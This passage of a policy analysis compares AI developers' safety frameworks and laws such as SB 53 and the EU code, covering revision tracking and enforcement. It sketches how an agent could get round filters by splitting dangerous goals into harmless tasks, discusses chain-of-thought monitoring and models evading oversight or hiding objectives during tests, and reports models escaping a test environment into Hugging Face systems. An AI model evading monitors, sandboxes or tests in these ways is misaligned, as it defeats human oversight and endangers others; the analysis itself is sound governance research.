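Safeguards against misuse rely most on language. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then test whether users can get round the refusals with a "jailbreak", such as a cleverly worded prompt. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate models that screen use and block what looks dangerous. These methods work when harmful use is recognisable from what people type or what the model writes. Someone who wanted dangerous materials through System B could set a dozen ordinary goals, such as comparing suppliers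 or completing a customs form, and a filter would have no reason to block any one of them. People can also split up questions to a chatbot, but the dangerous knowledge then has to appear in the answers, where a filter could still catch it. With System B, a developer could truthfully publish a refusal rate of 99 per cent on openly harmful goals and still know little about the risk. User verification and account moderation, which are also on Google DeepMind's list, would transfer more easily to a system like this.

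This threshold doesn't mention readable reasoning, but the safeguards for another do. Google DeepMind has a lower-tier threshold for models that are so aware of their situation, and so able to evade basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. If it judged the risk from internal use unacceptable, it would add safeguards, and its one example is monitoring the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer. Such monitoring is fragile even for language models, and it becomes less dependable as they learn to solve harder problems without writing out their steps. System B writes no reasoning to monitor. For a similar danger, Anthropic's recommendations mention code review, restricted access and monitoring of the model's behaviour, which would suit almost any system that acts on a computer.

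### Risks that nobody has listed

Both companies' thresholds cover dangers that people have already identified. A new kind of system may pose others, so it matters whether developers commit to looking for them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers were all from SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, according to how fully it addressed the point. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

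These scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational benchmark, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took aviation decades. The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

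The scores for identifying unknown risks are clearer, with all 12 companies between 0 and 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for emerging ones. None described a process for finding a category of danger not already on its list. Some may do this work without promising it. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but its framework did not commit it to continuing.

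This gap matters more than the others if the architecture changes. A company that never looks beyond its list of dangers can run every test perfectly and still miss a new one, whereas a company with no internal auditor may test carelessly but is still testing for a known danger. The list for language models is based on years of research and use, and much of that experience would not apply to a system that learned or acted differently.

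The way companies choose which risks to list would make the problem worse. Measurability is one of the criteria that OpenAI and Meta have published for including a risk, but the most worrying risks of a new kind of system may be ones nobody can measure yet. Cohere excludes risks from autonomous and self-replicating models partly because it considers the methods of existing studies immature. Early studies of any new system will also have immature methods.

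Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework goes slightly further than a fixed list. The company writes that it considers a wide range of risks in its research, continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other areas, and will update its approach "as appropriate". The company states these intentions but gives no method or schedule that an outsider could ask about.

SB 53 does not make up for this, because its definition of catastrophic risk limits what a framework must cover. Suppose SB 53 applied to System B, and 100,000 businesses used the system for their accounts. A popular accounting website changes its layout, System B mistakes one button for another, and every business loses its records, at a total cost of several billion dollars. Nobody has built a weapon or attacked a computer, and System B has not escaped anyone's control. On a plain reading, the accident falls outside the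 definition despite the size of the loss, so the developer would never have had to consider it.

The EU code is much better on this point. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But signatories must also list other risks that their models might pose, starting from broad types of harm. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, gives major accidents and threats to critical sectors as examples, so the accounting disaster would belong on the list. Signatories must consider incidents, near misses and information from similar models, and then analyse the nature and sources of each risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

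However, much of the information the code requires for this step comes from existing knowledge. Samwald and colleagues suggest web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases and forecasts. For the first system of its kind, there are no similar models to study and no incidents to review. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, partly addresses this problem. It covers four named categories of risk, plus any others that a model's particular abilities suggest. It also includes sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming, and feeding the findings back into the company's assessments. A company could adopt these provisions now, and they would need little rewriting for System B.

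System B is not automatically in the upper tier, so its developer would not have to carry out even the EU's version of the search. Developers that do have this duty send the results mainly to the AI Office. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* objects to the wider trend toward private disclosure in voluntary commitments and recent laws.

### Keeping a list of facts up to date

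Lists of facts need more updating than lists of subjects. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 results the California Report cited to show how little companies disclose, is an example. It used the same 100 questions in 2023 and 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed them significantly because developers were relying more on data generated by other models, data from their own users and reinforcement learning, which the old questions covered poorly. New questions cover the main sources of each type of training data, the agent protocols a model supports, and how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it.

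In their index, Wan and colleagues ask each developer which other models it derived its model from, including any teacher used in distillation. A truthful answer would show when a small product had learned from a much more powerful model, a case that California's compute threshold misses. SB 53 doesn't require this information in its transparency report, and adding it would take a new statute. Wan and colleagues could add the question because they run the index themselves, though the whole edition took them a year.

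Companies also score poorly on questions that fit their current models well. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Among the 13 companies, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people used their models and what effects this had.

The fall probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several questions and covered a different group of companies. Its researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score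 in 2025 was among the highest. Even a well-chosen list of facts to disclose produces little information when companies can choose not to answer.

### Whether specific content is a weakness

A developer that sells language models can reasonably publish a framework that deals mainly with them. Refusal rates and jailbreak tests are informative because they are specific, so a reader can compare this year's refusal rate with last year's. A promise of appropriate safeguards would apply to any architecture but tell the reader little about how safe a model is. Stelling and colleagues found many vague promises of this kind, with most companies using phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development.

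On this view, the law should keep the headings constant, and developers should replace the details as the technology changes. Anthropic similarly argues for a federal law that would let the public see safety practices without trying to "lock in specific technical approaches". Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially".

The defence works well for the headings. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy, and its list of their contents shows that neutral headings can call for a lot of detail. Each report has to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, what evidence it has about each model, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic could use the same headings to report on System B.

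It is hard to know when to replace the details. A biology quiz keeps producing scores after it has stopped measuring the danger, and a refusal rate can stay reassuringly high while people use the system in ways that never prompt a refusal. The search for unfamiliar risks is the part of a framework most likely to reveal these problems, but companies have barely written that part. A developer acting in good faith could therefore keep its old tests for a year or more after they had stopped being useful.

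Governance provisions would transfer best to other kinds of AI, because any system needs clear responsibility and independent checks inside the company. But they are thin in most frameworks, with a median score of 20 per cent. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A framework combining the best existing governance provisions would have scored 75 per cent, the highest figure for any part of the study. Companies could therefore improve the most durable part of their frameworks by copying one another, without waiting for better science.

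Specific tests would also be safer to rely on if developers stated the assumptions behind each one. A company could write beside a biology quiz score that the result is evidence only for a system whose written answers reflect what it can do. If it later built something like System B, its staff and readers could see from that note that the quiz might not apply. EU signatories already have to state in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a model's risks would fail, and a careful signatory could include this condition. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so a California developer would have to volunteer the information.

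## What happens when a framework is revised

A developer can rewrite its safety framework when it builds something new. The fourth premise is that the laws' requirement to update frameworks will make developers do this before the old text goes out of date. But a developer can also revise its framework to drop a promise that has become expensive, and it can describe both kinds of change in the same words.

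### The duty to review and explain

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but to update them only "as appropriate". A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" or require companies to list their changes or keep old versions online. A company could cut ten commitments, write that it had simplified the framework based on experience, and plausibly claim to have justified the change.

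The EU code requires more. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory to keep its Framework at least "state-of-the-art" and to give each update a version number, a date, and a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed. The signatory must do its yearly assessment early if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. It must send updates to the AI Office under the same five-business-day deadline as the original.

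One of the code's examples of such grounds comes close to describing an architecture change. A signatory should reassess early if it is about to make a material change to how it develops models and can foresee that the change will make the risk from one of them unacceptable. A signatory that sincerely believed its new design was safe would have no reason to reassess early. Every assessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, so a company that sold chatbots and planned to move to computer-using agents would have to consider in advance whether its tests suited agents. SB 53 has no equivalent.

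### Counting the changes that companies leave out

An update helps outsiders only if they can tell what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often they can, using every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each issued only one labelled version by September 2026, and all five documents were at least 18 months old. These companies were free to revise their frameworks but had not kept the public versions current, though they may have sent newer documents to officials.

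The other seven companies had revised their frameworks, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the next version, or moved it to another document. Together with the commitments that were new in the later versions, this produced 710 entries.

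A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, Google DeepMind wrote in one version that it "will" update its safety cases through red-teaming, and in the next that it "may" update them if necessary.

For each material change, Zhu then checked the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu classed a change as announced if readers of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the account identified the commitment or the group it belonged to but not the direction, and silent otherwise.

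Microsoft announced one revision only in part. In 2025 it promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would learn that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled. The legal minimum also seems to have led Microsoft to promise less frequent discussions, since both California and the EU accept a yearly review.

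The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, contained 27 material changes. Zhu classed 14 as announced, 10 as partly announced and 3 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partly announced changes, is 13 out of 27, or 48 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 3 out of 27, or 11 per cent.

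The table gives the results for the eight revisions that companies explained in some form. The last column leaves out new commitments, which have no older version to compare with.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Old commitments that changed: share weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
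| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% | 78% |

xAI made the other four revisions, and Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement about any of them. In the latest, from June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes. It replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could give dishonest answers in a standard test with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, but Zhu does not examine whether xAI justified the changes in a way that satisfied the law.

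Across all 12 revisions, 306 old commitments changed materially, and 230 of them became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Zhu therefore reports that 75 per cent of traced changes weaken or remove a commitment. This makes the revisions look worse than they are, because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added. If each of these counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would be a little under half. Zhu also counted 54 commitments that changed in both directions as weakened, and leaving them out lowers the 75 per cent figure to 70 per cent.

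Companies described strengthenings more fully than weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. In version 3.1 of its framework, which was mostly a strengthening, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of ten strengthenings and none of six weakenings. Under the lenient reading the gap almost vanishes, with 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings silent. Companies usually mentioned the area in which they had loosened something but not that they had loosened it, though they may not have meant to mislead.

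Longer explanations were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left 67 per cent of the changes at least partly unexplained, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 left a smaller share unexplained. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. There is also no sign that SB 53 has improved the explanations. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it.

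The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did all the independent re-coding. Their agreement shows that a reader can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but not that a human expert would reach the same judgements. Zhu also wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies the study covers.

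The models' ratings often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change. Two of the models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

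The strict rate was much more stable than the lenient one when Zhu rechecked the coding. It fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. Counting changes by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49 per cent. The companies' accounts probably fail to fully explain between half and two-thirds of material changes. Zhu has no comparable figure for other industries, so it is unclear whether this is unusual.

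### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would adopt stricter safeguards, and would pause training or release if it could not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, for instance, is now only a recommendation.

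Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It also took on new duties to publish Risk Reports and maintain a public "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

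In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

1. The old thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
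2. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway in federal policy.
3. One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

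Only the first reason is about the technology, and it would apply even more strongly to an unfamiliar kind of system. The others concern politics, cost and rivals, and would have been just as strong if language models had stopped changing in 2023. So whatever its merits, dropping the pause commitment was mostly not a response to new technology.

Some smaller changes responded to what models can now do. Anthropic noted in its announcement that models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first policy, but can now use computers and act on their own over many steps. Version 3.0 added a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. Its Risk Reports also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If System D's developer had a similar policy, the public might learn of a danger that SB 53's transparency reports would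 not cover.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund say they were initially critical of the revision but became more positive. They point out that a footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. Because reaching a threshold was expensive, the company also had a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company was unlikely to keep, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But they worry that other developers will copy the looser commitments without the extra transparency. They add that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and cyber operations from the policy without explanation.

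Zhu's count is consistent with Anthropic having been candid about its largest change and much less clear about smaller ones. Of the 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. It did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but were not yet understood well enough to have a threshold. A company facing an unfamiliar kind of system would need such a list.

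Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for version 2.2 and for each version after 3.0, but not for 3.0. The company promises in the policy to record differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for 3.0 is two sentences long. It describes the new version as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

Weaker wording does not always lead to weaker conduct. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. But a reader of the policy could not have predicted the pause, and Anthropic could resume releases without revising the policy.

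### Google DeepMind's research threshold

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, published that September, the model must have "been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". According to Zhu, the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

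Suppose AI progressed by one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, by 1.5 units in 2025 and by two in 2026. Progress in 2026 was twice as fast as the old baseline, which matches the example in version 2.0. But "historical rates" could include 2025, and progress in 2026 was only a third faster than in that year alone. A developer could honestly conclude that progress had not accelerated substantially. If progress sped up steadily, the baseline would rise with it, and the developer might never have to say that a model had crossed the threshold.

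Removing the word "can" may matter more. A model capable of doubling the pace of research would have reached the old threshold before anyone used it for that purpose, but it reaches the new one only after the acceleration has happened. If the threshold is meant to make the company add safeguards in time, the new wording is clearly weaker.

The company could reply that nobody has a good measure of AI progress, so the number was falsely precise. It could add that "e.g." made the doubling an illustration, not a requirement. This is a fair point about the number, and Zhu's own rules do not normally treat a change to an example as material. But the baseline years and the word "can" were part of the definition.

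Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework shows that a company could keep both a number and a fixed baseline. Its threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This was also ambiguous, because readers could not tell whether "progress" meant the pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of the company's researchers. Anthropic (2026) specified capabilities in version 3.1, which shows that a developer can respond to a vague measure by defining it better.

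Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also contained improvements, including a new threshold for harmful manipulation and wider oversight of internal deployments, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The company fully announced three of the seven changes that Zhu identified as strengthening the framework and none of the 17 identified as weakening it. Version 3.1 was considerably better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, on Substack, describes new, lower levels that prompt an assessment before a model reaches the main threshold, along with stronger security against misuse.

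### Telling adaptation from weakening

Companies have shown they can update their frameworks quickly. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions in less than three years. This supports the fourth premise, but only if the updates keep a framework both suited to the technology and demanding. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish changelogs and the reasons for their changes.

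Zhu's measure doesn't solve this problem. If a company selling a chatbot moved to something like System B, it might drop its biology quiz and its test of refusals, which would no longer make sense, and add a test of whether the agent can order dangerous materials and a limit on the accounts it may open. If Zhu's coders treated these as two removals and two additions, only the removals would count towards the share of commitments that weakened, so a sensible adaptation would look like a complete retreat.

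A reader can check whether the company's reason for a revision depends on the technology. If a new system cannot answer a quiz, that is a good reason to remove the quiz, whereas a competitor's lower standards would be an equally good or bad reason for any kind of AI. A reader can also check whether the replacement reveals as much about the same danger. System B's new test would, but Google DeepMind did not replace the fixed baseline in its research threshold.

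Some revisions are hard to judge. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to consider a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model than the last report covered. Zhu classes this as a weakening. For a system that changes gradually, like System A, a regular report might be better than a trigger based on compute. But Anthropic did not state that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, so few readers would have known to compare the two rules.

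Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they will accept, partly because this makes any weakening visible. For example, a company might commit to keeping the chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. If it changed architecture and replaced every test and safeguard, readers could still examine whether the new ones supported the same figure. Raising the limit to 1 in 1,000 would weaken the commitment for any type of system. However, companies cannot calculate such probabilities with much confidence, and they could adjust their estimates to fit the limit. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate.

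### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers need to know what changed as well as the justification for it. For example, in March 2026 Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its separate compliance framework for SB 53 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers cannot tell from this whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Zhu also found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the document, so readers could not compare them there.

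Making such a list would take little work, since the people who revise a framework know what they have changed. Anthropic already does something similar for its voluntary safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully modified, along with the goal's target date and outcome.

A redline would satisfy Zhu's proposal with even less effort. In Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, four of them weakenings. Anthropic described its two main edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The redline marked all five changes, but the company's written descriptions left two at least partly unexplained, including one that affected which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. Even with the redline, readers could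 not learn from Anthropic whether those two changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. A redline is also of little use for a complete rewrite, where almost every line is new.

The developer would still decide which changes were material and whether they tightened or loosened the framework. It might label a loosening as a clarification, and Zhu's coders often disagreed about similar questions. But an inaccurate entry is easier to challenge than a missing one if the old text is available, so the law should require companies to keep every version online. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the frontier.

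A more serious objection is that a company might write vaguer commitments from the start. One that promises only "appropriate tests" could drop a test without having to list the change as a weakening. SB 53 already encourages vagueness by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and a required list of weakenings would encourage it further. A company might also keep an outdated test because removing it would look bad. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting developers list each removed test with its replacement and a technical reason for the change. The maker of System B could write that it replaced its biology quiz with a purchasing test because the agent does not answer questions, and outside experts could dispute that claim.

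New York's new office could require such lists under its power to make rules. In the EU, the AI Office already receives the unredacted versions and could compare them itself. It might also interpret the duty to describe "how" a Framework changed as a duty to list the changes. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require the lists.

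## Whether disclosures can be checked and enforced

Zhu counted companies' changes to their frameworks using only the published versions. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework is harder, and checking whether a model is as safe as the company reports is harder still. The fifth premise, that outsiders can check the disclosures, depends on how much they can learn and on what they can do when they catch a company breaking the rules.

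### Fines and other powers

Under the penalty section of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue. The section sets no penalty for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million that never publishes its basic transparency report.

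According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for a company that takes in $20 billion. Several violations would bring a larger total penalty, but the section has no rule for counting them, so a developer that skipped a promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five.

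Illinois sets the same maximum penalty for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois law can also be enforced only by the state. A company that operates without its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day.

The EU's powers are much stronger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission can therefore check the claims in a Model Report. It has had these powers only since August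 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

SB 53 gives no state official a comparable right to test a model, so the Attorney General may depend on employees for evidence. Only employees will have seen a system like the invented System D, which never leaves its developer. But late amendments to the bill narrowed its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Illinois act, which closely follows California's, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while working on an ordinary product feature might not qualify. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors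 every quarter.

### The incentive to promise little

Suppose one company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every frontier model for at least four weeks before release. If it gives them only three, it has broken the law. Another company writes that it may involve outside experts where appropriate, so it could involve none for years without clearly breaking its commitment. The first company's commitment is more useful to the public but exposes the company to more legal risk.

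Raising the fines would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because companies would risk larger penalties for breaking precise promises but still risk almost nothing by making vague ones. Lawmakers would also have to set a minimum level of detail. New York partly does this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. California's ten compulsory subjects prevent a company from publishing an empty framework, but it can still fill one with phrases like "where appropriate".

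Fines give developers some incentive to keep their commitments vague, but probably a modest one because the fines are small. A company with billions in revenue has little financial reason to avoid a useful commitment just because breaking it might cost $1 million, though it may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. Customers may also prefer a company that makes firm commitments. The small fines probably also give companies only a modest incentive to keep their promises.

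### The first accusations

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The accusation came in the law's first year and tests the duty to follow a published framework.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. The company committed to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards gave any tiers.

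OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements.

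OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments made under its framework and their results, so the system cards would still seem incomplete. Alternatively, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness assessments served the same purpose, but that would be harder to maintain for loss of control if they did not cover it. The accusation looks plausible on the facts Forlini reported. But only the Attorney General can take it to court, where the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million.

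The Midas Project found the discrepancy by comparing one public document with others, without access to a model. It could do the same if OpenAI's next product were a computer-using agent like System B. This kind of check should still work after almost any architecture change, but only when a company has promised something specific. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the rule as "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

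A more serious event tested the duty to report incidents in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

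California's reporting threshold does not depend on the type of model, but it would be particularly unhelpful after an architecture change. Near misses may be the best early evidence of what can go wrong with an unfamiliar system, and California does not require developers to report most of them.

### What tests cannot show

Comparing documents can show that a company broke a promise, but not that a model is safe. The usual evidence for safety is *behavioural assurance*, meaning tests of what a model does and attempts to make it misbehave. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such evidence cannot support some of the claims regulators care about most. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company.

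Testers can prove that a model is able to break into a computer by getting it to do so. Showing that a model lacks a property is harder. If testers look for a hidden objective, such as avoiding replacement, and find nothing, their record would be the same whether the model has no such objective or behaved well because it recognised the test.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model with one would always recognise a test and behave well. A thousand passed tests would leave the estimate at 5 per cent, because the model would pass whether or not it had a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective failed one test in 1,000 on average, the same results would lower the estimate to about 1.9 per cent. Tests are informative only if such a model sometimes fails them, and no outsider can be sure how often it would.

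Seth and Sankarapu compare laws by estimating each one's "audit gap", the difference between the access to a model needed to check the claims the law relies on and the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They rank access in five levels: observing a model's behaviour, reading its documentation, partial access to its internals, full access to them, and access built into the state. They rate a law green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if evaluators would need access that developers do not provide at scale.

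Of the seven laws and policies compared most closely, only SB 53 is rated red. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is rated amber. Singapore's AI Verify scheme is rated highest, between green and amber, because many of the claims it covers can be broken down into separate tests.

The rating calls for some caution, partly because SB 53 does not require a company to prove that its model has no hidden objective. A developer can comply by describing its tests honestly and admitting what they would miss, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law while outsiders remain unable to check the underlying claim. They also accept that the ratings are partly a matter of judgement, since they had to decide how much access an evaluator should be able to expect. They overstate the change from the vetoed SB 1047 when they describe SB 53 as having dropped its civil penalties, because SB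 53 has penalties of its own. None of this affects their central argument that readers have no good way to check a company's report that its model is unlikely to evade control.

### Looking inside the model

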